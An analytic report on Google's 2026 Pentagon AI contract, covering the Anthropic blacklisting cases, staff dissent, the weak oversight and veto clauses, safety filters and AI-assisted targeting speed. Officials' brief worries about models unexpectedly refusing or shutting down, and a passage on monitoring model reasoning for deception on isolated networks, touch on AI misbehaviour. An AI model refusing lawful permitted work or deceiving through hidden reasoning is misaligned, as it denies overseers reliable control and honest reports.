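In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled one designation unlawful. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She thought officials would not have kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation if they had feared sabotage. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with it.

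According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the government's lawyers had argued that an AI model is too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would a piece of hardware. This concern is reasonable for any model on a military network, including Gemini and ChatGPT as well as Claude, so it does not by itself justify excluding one supplier.

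On 25 September a federal appeal court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat Anthropic's restrictions as a risk and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other business.

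Anthropic asked the full appeal court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote.

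The outcome matters to Google, which is not a party to the case. If the September ruling survives, suppliers that seek firmer limits at contract renewal will know that the Pentagon can lawfully treat those limits as a security risk. A win for Anthropic would remove that threat, but the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes.

### The staff letter

The employees' letter to Pichai reached the press on 27 April, while its signatories still believed negotiations were under way. They wrote that, "as people working on AI", they knew the systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). These concerns roughly match the two warnings, since mistakes matter most when nobody has time to check a target and concentrated power is most worrying when the permitted uses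 include surveillance.

The letter asked Google to refuse all classified work, a broader refusal than Anthropic ever made. Such a ban would have been simple to apply, because staff could have known whether Google had kept to it without learning what happened on a secret network. But it would also have ruled out harmless uses, such as translating secret documents or planning a rescue.

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. The researcher said many colleagues still did not know about the agreement, because Google had never clearly told staff that it was negotiating or had signed. Google "proudly" worked with the US military, according to an internal memo that did not explicitly acknowledge the deal. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 one night through a group on the messaging app Signal. The number of signatures is therefore a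 poor measure of staff opinion, because people who had not heard of the agreement could not sign and those who did sign were not a random sample.

Google gave in to staff pressure over Maven in 2018 but did not do so in 2026. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks staff have lost influence because of layoffs and because Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used for organising. The commercial situation had also changed since 2018, when Google could leave one project. In 2026 the Pentagon was writing the same demand into all its AI contracts.

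### Mayrhofer and Turner

Mayrhofer, the Android security director, had been at Google since 2017. TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* described the farewell note he sent colleagues on 18 May, which Business Insider obtained. In it, he called himself a pacifist who would not work for "militaries engaging in offensive warfare". He also criticised Google for retreating from its climate goals, so the Pentagon was not his only reason for leaving.

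He wrote that what the current US government regarded as lawful had repeatedly violated international law. Whether or not that is true, a contract that relies on the law gives little comfort to someone who distrusts the customer's reading of it. Mayrhofer, who is also a professor in Austria, feared that the government might use Google's AI for mass surveillance of Europeans, whom a restriction on domestic surveillance would not protect.

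Turner left on 9 June after a longer campaign that began in January, when federal immigration officers shot people dead and he learned that Google sold cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security. As the Pentagon pressed AI companies for broader terms, he turned to the military negotiations. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract language and oversight. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner. Turner also tried to persuade Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign. Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner saw no sign that Dean made the threat.

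Turner argues that the agreement appears to violate the 2018 pledge against supporting autonomous weapons, because Google signed away its ability to restrict how the Pentagon uses its AI. Turner is right if support includes selling a general-purpose model to an armed force that might one day build it into a weapon. Under a narrower definition, Google would have to help with an actual weapon, and nobody has shown that it has. The anonymous DeepMind researcher, who also opposed the deal, told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too slow and too large to run on something like a drone.

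### Permitted uses and documented uses

The range of military uses that Google permits grew greatly between 2018 and May 2026. In 2018 the company refused weapons work and some kinds of surveillance that US law allowed. By May 2026 it had agreed to allow any lawful use, including on the networks where the Pentagon plans its operations. The change looks smaller when measured from early 2026, because by then Google had already dropped those exclusions and had reportedly accepted the same wording for unclassified work.

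The evidence of actual use is much more modest. The best-documented military use of Gemini is on GenAI.mil. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok became available there only around the end of August, so most of the 1.3 million people who had tried the platform by May had probably used Gemini. They could use it for unclassified planning but could not lawfully enter classified target folders.

The little public evidence about classified networks points to companies other than Google. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude months earlier, according to Vincent. About 90 per cent of the whole transition was complete, eight days after the 180-day limit expired. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He mentioned Gemini only when explaining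 the danger of relying on one supplier, asking what would have happened if that supplier's model had been Gemini "or some other model that hadn't kept up with the frontier".

Judging by that remark, Gemini was probably not one of Maven's main language models in September 2026. If it had become central to Maven, Michael would have had an obvious reason to name it. But the remark does not prove that Maven users lack Gemini, because Michael was comparing a few products for reporters, not listing everything on the network, and he had an interest in praising the replacements for Claude. It is also unknown whether other classified units were using Gemini, and for what.

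The contracts therefore mostly expanded what the military is permitted to do with Google's AI. Under the reported wording, the Pentagon could start using Gemini to draft target nominations without first negotiating a broader permitted use with Google. The anonymous DeepMind researcher worried less about what Gemini could do in May than about the precedent, because companies may find it hard to tighten such terms once more capable models arrive.

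## What the contract's oversight clause requires and who can enforce it

If the Pentagon starts using Gemini to draft target nominations, the part of Google's agreement most likely to matter is one sentence about human oversight. The agreement's text is secret, and outsiders know the sentence because The Information quoted it in April 2026, citing a person familiar with the matter. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report. A Google spokesperson used similar words in public that week, which makes the quotation more credible, but definitions or exceptions elsewhere in the agreement could change the sentence's effect.

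### The reported wording

In this sentence, the parties agree that Google's AI system "is not intended for, and should not be used for," certain purposes. "Not intended for" describes a purpose. A manufacturer can say that a ladder is not intended for use as a bridge without promising anything about what buyers will do with it. Contract drafters normally write "shall not" or "will not," rather than "should not," when they mean to create a duty.

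Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who compared Google's terms with OpenAI's, thinks the wording has no legal force, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. On his reading, it signals that such uses would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon could go ahead with them without breaching the contract. He is probably right, because the Pentagon's lawyers know how to write a prohibition, and OpenAI's contract contains several. The best argument against him is the phrase "the parties agree", since companies usually put agreed terms in a contract in order to rely on them.

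The uses in question are domestic mass surveillance and "autonomous weapons (including target selection)". Lawyers could read the words in brackets narrowly, as covering only target selection by an autonomous weapon. The clause would then not apply if Gemini proposed warehouses as targets and a person decided whether to strike each one. On a broader reading, the words cover any selection of targets by AI, including the AI-assisted kind that Liguori warned about.

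Grammar supports the narrow reading, since "including" normally introduces an example of what comes before it. But an autonomous weapon selects targets by definition, so on that reading the words in brackets add almost nothing, and courts tend to assume that contract terms have a purpose. Google's public statement does not resolve the question, because the spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) referred to "autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight" and did not mention target selection.

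The sentence ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control", so it expresses disapproval of autonomous weapons only when that oversight is missing. The condition may also apply to domestic mass surveillance, in which case the clause expresses no disapproval of mass surveillance that is appropriately supervised.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. A commander could choose an area, a time limit and a type of target, launch a drone, and watch a screen with a stop button. The word "control", which the spokesperson left out, arguably requires that the commander be able to intervene, but it does not require anyone to approve each attack. The reported wording does not identify who decides what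 oversight is appropriate, so in practice the Pentagon would.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's own policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, also uses the word "appropriate". It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This policy may be about to change. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The 2023 version is still the latest available to the public, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the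 update.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if a new version of the policy sped up the fielding of weapons, shortened their testing or limited human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

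Even the 2023 version of the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people assume it is stricter. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy defence secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent. In 2021 a US Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* responded, "He is simply wrong." That article concerned the 2012 text, but Breaking Defense reported that a Pentagon official said in 2023 that the new one was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon system.

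It is doubtful whether the directive covers AI-assisted target selection. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The definition includes systems that identify potential targets, point them out to operators or rank the selected ones, provided the operator still makes the decision. That closely describes AI-assisted target selection, but the directive applies only to weapon systems and leaves the definition of that term to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

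Whether the directive covers a piece of software therefore seems to depend on what the software is part of. The directive would cover a program built into a missile launcher to find targets for it, but probably not a language model at a headquarters that drafts target nominations for whichever aircraft or battery is free. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports this view, arguing that treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition.

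If the directive did apply, the Pentagon would have to test the software realistically, train its users and give them an interface they could readily understand. Officers could cite these rules to object to a screen that hid how old the intelligence was. But semi-autonomous systems are exempt from the directive's requirement for senior officials' approval, and the directive sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of targets per reviewer. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which apply to its AI more generally, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and set no such limits either.

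### The veto clause and the safety filters

Google's agreement also states that it gives the company no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Turner's summary on social media was that Google "can't veto usage", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

A company that cannot stop an operation can still be entitled to complain afterwards that the customer broke a promise, so the lack of a veto does not by itself make the oversight clause unenforceable. Google's difficulty is that the veto clause leaves it unable to intervene beforehand and, if Bullock is right about "should not", the oversight clause contains no promise that the customer could break.

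The sentence does not cover unlawful decisions, but this gives Google little room to object because the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful.

The agreement also requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. An ordinary reason for this is that a model trained for the public may refuse to discuss which bomb would destroy a bunker, even when a military planner has a lawful need for the answer. The published reports do not establish whether Google may turn down a particular request or whether some filters must stay in place.

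The Pentagon's general policy suggests it would expect few refusals. Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026 told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) argues that the instruction covers a model's built-in technical guardrails as well as contract terms. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks technical controls may achieve what contract terms cannot, because they can block a use when someone attempts it.

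A filter inside the model also keeps working on a network its maker cannot see, so Google's duty to adjust filters affects one of the few controls it could have there. This matters more for the warning about scope than for the one about speed. A filter could make Gemini refuse to profile a political dissident, but an ordinary filter cannot detect whether an officer spent ten minutes or ten seconds reading a nomination.

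### What Google can see and stop

Turner recalls that Google's managers often reassured worried staff that the Pentagon would have "only API access". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. When an ordinary business uses Gemini this way, its requests go to Google's servers, where Google can monitor them.

Turner thinks the reassurance is misleading, because a commander would be unlikely to send the details of a secret mission to Google's commercial data centres. He guesses that Google installs servers running Gemini inside the government's secure computing cluster, which has no connection to the company. Military software would still reach Gemini through an API, but the requests would never leave the cluster.

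He presents this as a guess and does not claim to have seen the installation. It is plausible because networks at these security levels have to be isolated from commercial cloud systems, and Gemini had been available for such networks since 2025. API access may still protect Google's property, since a customer who can only send requests does not necessarily get a copy of the model to alter. But it would not give Google any information about what the requests were.

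Isolation also removes a technical safeguard. AI companies look for signs of deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and Turner doubts that a military data centre would have staff trained to do this. This reasoning could also help an investigator find out why a nomination included a detail found in no source. The Pentagon could train its own people to read it, so this gap is easier to close than Google's lack of access.

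Google might still learn something from employees with security clearances who maintain the system, or from orders for more servers. But an order for servers shows only that use has grown, and an employee who saw secret target folders could not freely describe them to colleagues in London. The staff who petitioned Pichai similarly argued that the company's own representatives could not know how the military used its AI on these networks. Turner had proposed keeping targeting off those networks. His *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a published version of the proposal he sent to Hassabis, would require targeting work to run in a cloud that the company could monitor and suspend.

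Google also has limited power to stop a use. If Turner's guess is right, the company could withhold updates and technical support, refuse to renew the agreement, or terminate it if the unpublished terms allow. Even then, a model already running on the Pentagon's servers might keep working.

To keep it that way, the White House's June memorandum told national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or prevent its use. Suppliers also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum came after Google signed its contract, and nobody has reported whether it changed the company's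 terms.

Even a binding clause might be of little use in a dispute. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a company typically has to keep working while it pursues its complaint, and the usual remedy is money, paid months or years later. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which give a supplier only the remedies it negotiated. It is unclear which kind Google has. eWeek describes the April deal as an amendment to the $200 million contract, while The Decoder reports that it extended an agreement from November. If Gemini reached Maven through Palantir, a separate commercial contract between Google and Palantir could determine what Google was entitled to know.

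### OpenAI's published terms

On 28 February 2026, OpenAI released part of its own agreement for classified work, and two days later it added wording on surveillance. The comparison below covers those extracts, from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and the reported terms of Google's deal.

| | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control | "Will not be used to independently direct" them where law or policy requires human control |
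| Domestic surveillance | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used for" surveillance of US persons, including through bought data |
| Safety filters | Google helps adjust them on request | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |
| Where the model runs | Not published | In the cloud only, never on a weapon or other device |
| Company staff | Not published | Cleared engineers and safety researchers take part |
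| If the Pentagon breaks the terms | No right to veto lawful operations; other remedies unknown | OpenAI could terminate |

OpenAI's "will not" and "shall not" create the kind of duties that Bullock found missing from Google's clause. But the promise about weapons applies only where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, the promise may seldom apply. Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" in the surveillance promise could exclude information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task.

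The contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and OpenAI maintains that its systems must keep to that version even if the Pentagon later relaxes the policy. This could be valuable because the directive is being rewritten, but Tillipman cautions that nobody can assess how the restriction works without the contract's full text. The 2023 version also already permits autonomous weapons.

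OpenAI's strongest protection is technical. It runs its own filters and says it can independently verify whether the Pentagon respects its limits. If this works as described, OpenAI has the monitoring power that Liguori accused the industry of giving away. The only evidence is the company's own account, and its contract may not settle what happens when a filter blocks something lawful. Altman told employees they "do not get to make operational decisions", and he hoped the government would tolerate the filters even if they annoyed it. The June memorandum makes that tolerance less certain, because a filter that blocks a lawful request is arguably a means of preventing the system's use.

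OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. That is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a working link could in principle receive its target from a model in a data centre. The filters and the contract would then have to prevent this.

The two companies' terms on AI-assisted target selection differ less than the table suggests. No published term in OpenAI's contract bars its models from drafting target nominations. The contract prohibits letting the AI take over high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval, but an officer meets that requirement by clicking "approve".

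### Two minutes per nomination

Suppose Gemini runs on a classified network and turns intelligence reports into target nominations. An analyst approves one nomination every two minutes, or 240 in an eight-hour shift. The nominations then go to a lawyer and a commander.

The analyst's unit would probably not be in breach of Google's agreement. If Bullock is right, no misuse of this kind could breach the clause. Even if he is wrong, Google would have to show that "target selection" includes nominations that people approve, and that two minutes falls short of "appropriate" oversight. The Pentagon could answer that the lawyer and the commander are also part of the oversight, and on Toh's reading the Pentagon might not need the analyst at all.

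Two minutes may be enough to review an air base if specialists finished its target folder last week. But if Gemini has condensed forty reports about a warehouse, two minutes leaves three seconds per report, so the analyst is approving the summary rather than checking the reports. Neither Google's clause nor Directive 3000.09 distinguishes between these cases.

Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would rule out systems whose speed, volume or complexity "functionally precludes genuine human evaluation" of individual attacks, even if a person is nominally in charge. Reviewers under the framework would consider how many recommendations each person has to check and how much time they have for each decision relative to its difficulty. The warehouse would probably fail this test and the air base would probably pass. The framework sets no fixed time limit, so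 the Pentagon and the supplier could still disagree about cases in between.

The analyst and the analyst's colleagues and superiors are the most likely to know about the two-minute reviews. If the software logs when each nomination is opened and approved, an inspector could work out how long each review took, but not whether the analyst spent that time reading. Google would probably not know unless someone with a clearance told it.

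The commander could act the same day by adding analysts, accepting a longer queue or sending doubtful nominations back. Senior Pentagon officials could order the same steps across the armed forces, and Congress could demand the logs. Google could raise the matter with the Pentagon, but under the reported terms it could not insist on a slower pace. If it withdrew its support to force a change, it would risk the kind of retaliation Anthropic faced.

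The family of someone killed in a mistaken strike would have even less chance of enforcing the clause, because such an agreement binds only the parties that signed it. They might try to sue Google for its own part in the harm. Turner's proposal cites a 2026 US appeal court ruling that upheld a $42 million verdict against the defence contractor CACI for harm arising from services it provided under government direction. No court has yet held an AI supplier liable on similar grounds, and the family would first need evidence from a classified network that Gemini had helped select the target.

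## Why the Pentagon and Google defend faster targeting and the contracts

The Pentagon and Google have both defended their choices at length, but their arguments often concern different questions, such as whether speed helps an army fight, whether reviewers still catch mistakes at that speed, and whether the company that built the software should have a say in its use. These questions are separate, so someone could consistently believe that speed wins battles, that the present checks are poor, and that Google should have no say in how the military uses its software.

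### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon also calls itself, set out its case in the 9 January memorandum to senior leaders in which Hegseth also ordered "any lawful use" terms for AI contracts. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what its makers or users intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was accepting some unintended behaviour from the software in order to have it sooner. But he did not define the word, and may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices.

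Most of the memorandum concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt AI rather than how quickly officers approve targets. One of its seven priority projects, for example, aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years", which refers to developing new weapons from technical intelligence, not to faster strikes. Another project, Agent Network, is closer to Liguori's concern. It would build AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on the "operational cycle-time" of every priority project, so officials will probably try to shorten those steps.

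Militaries have a sound reason to want faster targeting. A missile crew that parks, fires and leaves within 20 minutes is safe from a headquarters that needs 30 minutes to approve and carry out a strike. If software cuts that to 15 minutes, the headquarters can destroy the launcher before it fires again, which may save the people the next missile would have hit. Speed can also protect aircrews, because an air force that strikes many air-defence sites at once faces fewer of them afterwards.

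How much speed helps depends on the target. Cutting the process from 15 minutes to five adds little if the crew stays for 20, and a building that has stood for decades, like the school in Minab, will still be there the next day. The Pentagon could answer that a surprise attack has to hit fixed and mobile sites at the same time, but the United States and Israel chose the date of their attack on Iran, so staff could in principle have checked the fixed sites in the weeks before it. The Pentagon's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days gives little idea of how often speed was necessary, because it combines targets that were about to move with those that could have waited.

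Another weakness of the race argument is that if each army shortens its reviews because the other might, both make more mistakes and neither necessarily gains a lead. Hegseth does not discuss this in the memorandum, but he would presumably reply that the United States cannot control what its opponents do, and that falling behind them would be worse.

### Whether AI can make strikes more accurate

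Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, and the Red Cross both think suitable AI tools could help protect civilians. This argument for AI doesn't depend on beating an opponent, and their opinions are more persuasive because neither is promoting the Pentagon's programme.

Software has an advantage in tedious identification tasks, such as comparing old and new satellite images of every site on a list. That kind of check could have saved the school in Minab. The critics' best reply is that armed forces have mostly bought software to find targets, and Lewis himself says they rarely ask for features that prevent harm. Human analysts were also more accurate in the few figures available from actual operations, although those figures are old. Specialists on both sides could therefore agree about what the technology can do and still disagree about whether the Pentagon is using it that way.

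A second argument is that AI frees time for hard cases, though the commander decides how that time is used. Suppose a headquarters handles 300 nominations a day and software saves ten minutes of clerical work on each, or 50 hours in total. If 30 of the nominations are doubtful, the commander could use those hours to give each of them another 100 minutes of review. Or the commander could ask for 150 more nominations at 20 minutes each, which would leave no extra time for the doubtful ones.

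Hegseth's choice of measurements makes the second outcome more likely. He told the Pentagon's AI office to track how fast projects deploy, how long their operations take, how much people use the systems and how they affect missions. "Mission impact" could include mistakes that reviewers prevented, but the public text of the Department of War memorandum does not mention this, and none of its measures covers the time people spend checking a target. A classified annex may include more detail.

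Better tools might also raise the legal standard. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends partly on the equipment available. A commander in a hurry could plausibly argue that there was no time to compare old and new images when the comparison took an analyst half a day. That excuse is much weaker if software can do it in seconds. On this view, supporters of AI should welcome stricter rules on verification, since their technology makes those rules easier to follow.

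A real gain in accuracy might not reduce total harm. Suppose software halves the average number of civilian deaths per strike, from 0.4 to 0.2, and commanders respond by striking three times as often. A hundred strikes would have killed 40 civilians, while 300 kill 60. Supporters can reply that the additional strikes might save lives overall by ending the war sooner. That is possible, but comparing deaths per strike cannot show it, and nobody can observe how long the same war would have lasted without the software.

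### The claim that people still decide

The Pentagon can answer fears of automation by pointing out that people still make the decision to strike, as they do in its demonstrations of Maven. Human approval has some value, because a commander who approved a strike can be questioned, disciplined or prosecuted, and may know things that were never entered in a database.

Google makes a similar commitment. In a memo to staff about the April agreement, its head of global affairs wrote that the company's AI was "not appropriate for" use in connection with autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Hassabis went further in February 2025, saying he did not think the world should have lethal autonomous weapons, though he added that some countries were building them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025).

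Even if all of this is true, the checks can still fail, as they did at Minab. Scholars at the Pentagon's own university have also questioned how much stays the same when the military adopts AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano describe the rapid spread of commercial language models across military networks as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority. An officer who chooses among ten targets ranked by software still makes a choice, but the software has already influenced which ten the officer sees.

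Two of Hegseth's orders could make good checks harder. He wants the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. Newer models may well make fewer errors, and soldiers could reasonably complain about having to use last year's. But if the model changes every few months, its errors may differ from the ones reviewers have learned to look for.

The other order created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed. Many such procedures are probably needlessly slow, so the board could do useful work. But Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy rather than a statute, so on its face the board's power could extend to the directive's testing rules, although Hegseth does not mention the directive in the memorandum.

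The disagreement about checks is the easiest of these to settle with evidence. Records of how long reviewers spent on each nomination, how many nominations they rejected and how many strikes were mistaken would help a lot. A rejection rate alone would not be enough, because a headquarters that rejects almost nothing might have excellent nominations or careless reviewers.

### Whether a supplier should set limits

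Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has given two main reasons why suppliers should not restrict what the military does with their AI. One is reliability. After US forces raided Venezuela in January 2026 and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether its AI had been used in the raid. Anthropic has called this a routine question, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access, according to Fortune (2026). Michael recalled thinking that US forces could be left at risk in the next fight: "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened."

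Anyone who depends on a missile-defence system would share this worry. But it is mainly a reason to test the software and keep a second model ready, which the Pentagon has since arranged by signing with eight companies. The worry also applies to some limits more than others. A safety filter could interrupt a battle if it misread a request for help with air defence, but a contract term that bars a model from surveillance of Americans need not.

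Michael also argued that letting a company set policy is "not democratic." Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, he told reporters, and the Pentagon would not let "any one company dictate a new set of policies" on top of these, according to Breaking Defense.

Michael's argument is strong when applied to military operations. No voter chose Google's executives, and a company that could switch off a military system during an attack would hold dangerous power. But a company that states its limits before signing a contract is deciding what to sell, as companies ordinarily do, and the Pentagon can refuse the terms and buy from a rival. Michael could answer that only a handful of companies make the best models, so if all of them insisted on the same limits, those limits would work much like a law. In 2026, however, Anthropic was nearly alone in insisting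 on its limits, and its competitors took the work.

He also assumes that elected politicians have settled the rules, but they have settled only some of them, and not whether to allow autonomous weapons. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the USA Freedom Act and the Fourth Amendment all seem to protect Americans from surveillance, as Nolan notes, but they don't stop the government from buying their data from brokers. Michael treats whatever Congress has left open as permitted. A critic can reply that Congress has not caught up, and that a supplier's refusal does not harm democracy in the meantime. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" wording without a vote in Congress, though he answers to an elected president and Congress could overrule him.

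An essay in Small Wars Journal accuses Anthropic of "risk management dressed as moral philosophy" and objects to a system in which procurement officers and companies negotiate the rules for AI in war, so that one founder can end up setting them according to personal conscience. The objection supports Michael's complaint about Anthropic, but it applies equally when the company gives way, because the public still has no part in the negotiations and usually cannot read the resulting agreement.

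Removing a supplier's limits does not give the military control either. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the US military, even though taxpayers paid for its development. They argue that the military has little capacity to oversee the models and data behind its decisions because it mostly rents its AI. They want the government to rebuild that expertise while still buying commercial products where they make sense. If they are right, Michael has won the argument over who writes the rules but still lacks the means to make sure the software follows them.

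Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, distinguishes the charge that Anthropic acted undemocratically from the more practical charge that it was naive to set conditions on such a powerful technology, because a state will crush any company that tries. Google's executives could have signed because they feared that outcome, even if they didn't believe that setting conditions was undemocratic. That would make the agreement understandable as a business decision, but it would not show that the terms were good.

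### Google's case for helping democracies

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave staff the company's fullest defence of the agreement in a memo on 28 April, a day after Google signed it. According to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*, he wrote that the company had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days" and that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". He added that Google was acting in line with other major AI laboratories, and that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems for national security.

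Walker also reminded staff that Google had done classified work before, citing cyber security, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans. These examples show that secrecy alone does not make a project harmful, which is a fair answer to employees who wanted Google to refuse all classified work. They are a weaker defence of the April agreement, because none of them involves choosing targets, which the new terms allow.

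The point about open-source AI is harder to assess. If freely available models are nearly as good as Gemini, Google's refusal would have changed little on the battlefield, but its agreement also does little for democracies. Walker could reply that Gemini is better or safer than the free models, so democratic armies gain from having it. That is plausible, but it also means that Google's decision matters and that the company bears some responsibility for the consequences.

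Hassabis has defended Google's military work in more personal terms. He was DeepMind's chief executive until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). In April 2025, Perrigo asked him whether he had compromised on military work for the chance to build human-level AI (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, 2025). Hassabis said he didn't think so. He said the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and people could no longer take it for granted that democratic values would win. He also said that working with governments helps Google enter regulated industries such as banking and healthcare.

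In the same interview, he said that Google's principles had not changed, a claim Turner disputes. He argued that the fundamental test had always been whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and that Google still respected international law and human rights. That test is hard to apply when Google permits every lawful purpose on a network it cannot see. Its reviewers can estimate the benefits and harm of a model sold for one known purpose, but here they have to guess at both, and they will rarely learn whether they guessed right.

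The examples Hassabis gives are also much narrower than the contract. In both 2025 interviews he spoke of defending against cyber attacks and biological threats, where he thought Google had a duty to help because it was uniquely capable. He gave similar examples at a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, where another executive said the company was "leaning more" into national security work, according to TechSpot. Many employees who opposed the April agreement might have accepted a contract limited to cyber and biological defense. Supporting democracies is a reason to do some military work, but it does not explain why Google needed to permit all of it.

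Hassabis has said he is comfortable that Google has the right committees and senior people to weigh these trade-offs. Turner disagrees. He says Hassabis once wanted safeguards for DeepMind that did not depend on trust, but later decided that having a say in decisions would be more useful. Turner thinks the April agreement shows how little that say was worth, because it contained no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Outsiders cannot tell, because nobody has published the earlier drafts.

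### The drone-swarm contest

Google has one good example of restraint. Early in 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It was among the successful applicants, but on 11 February it told the government it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

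Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said that the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about the ethics review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints the Bloomberg report, adds that several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed. The ethics review may have been decisive or only one reason among several. Still, Google gave up a chance at military money after its reviewers had looked at the project, which suggests that the reviews are not a pure formality.

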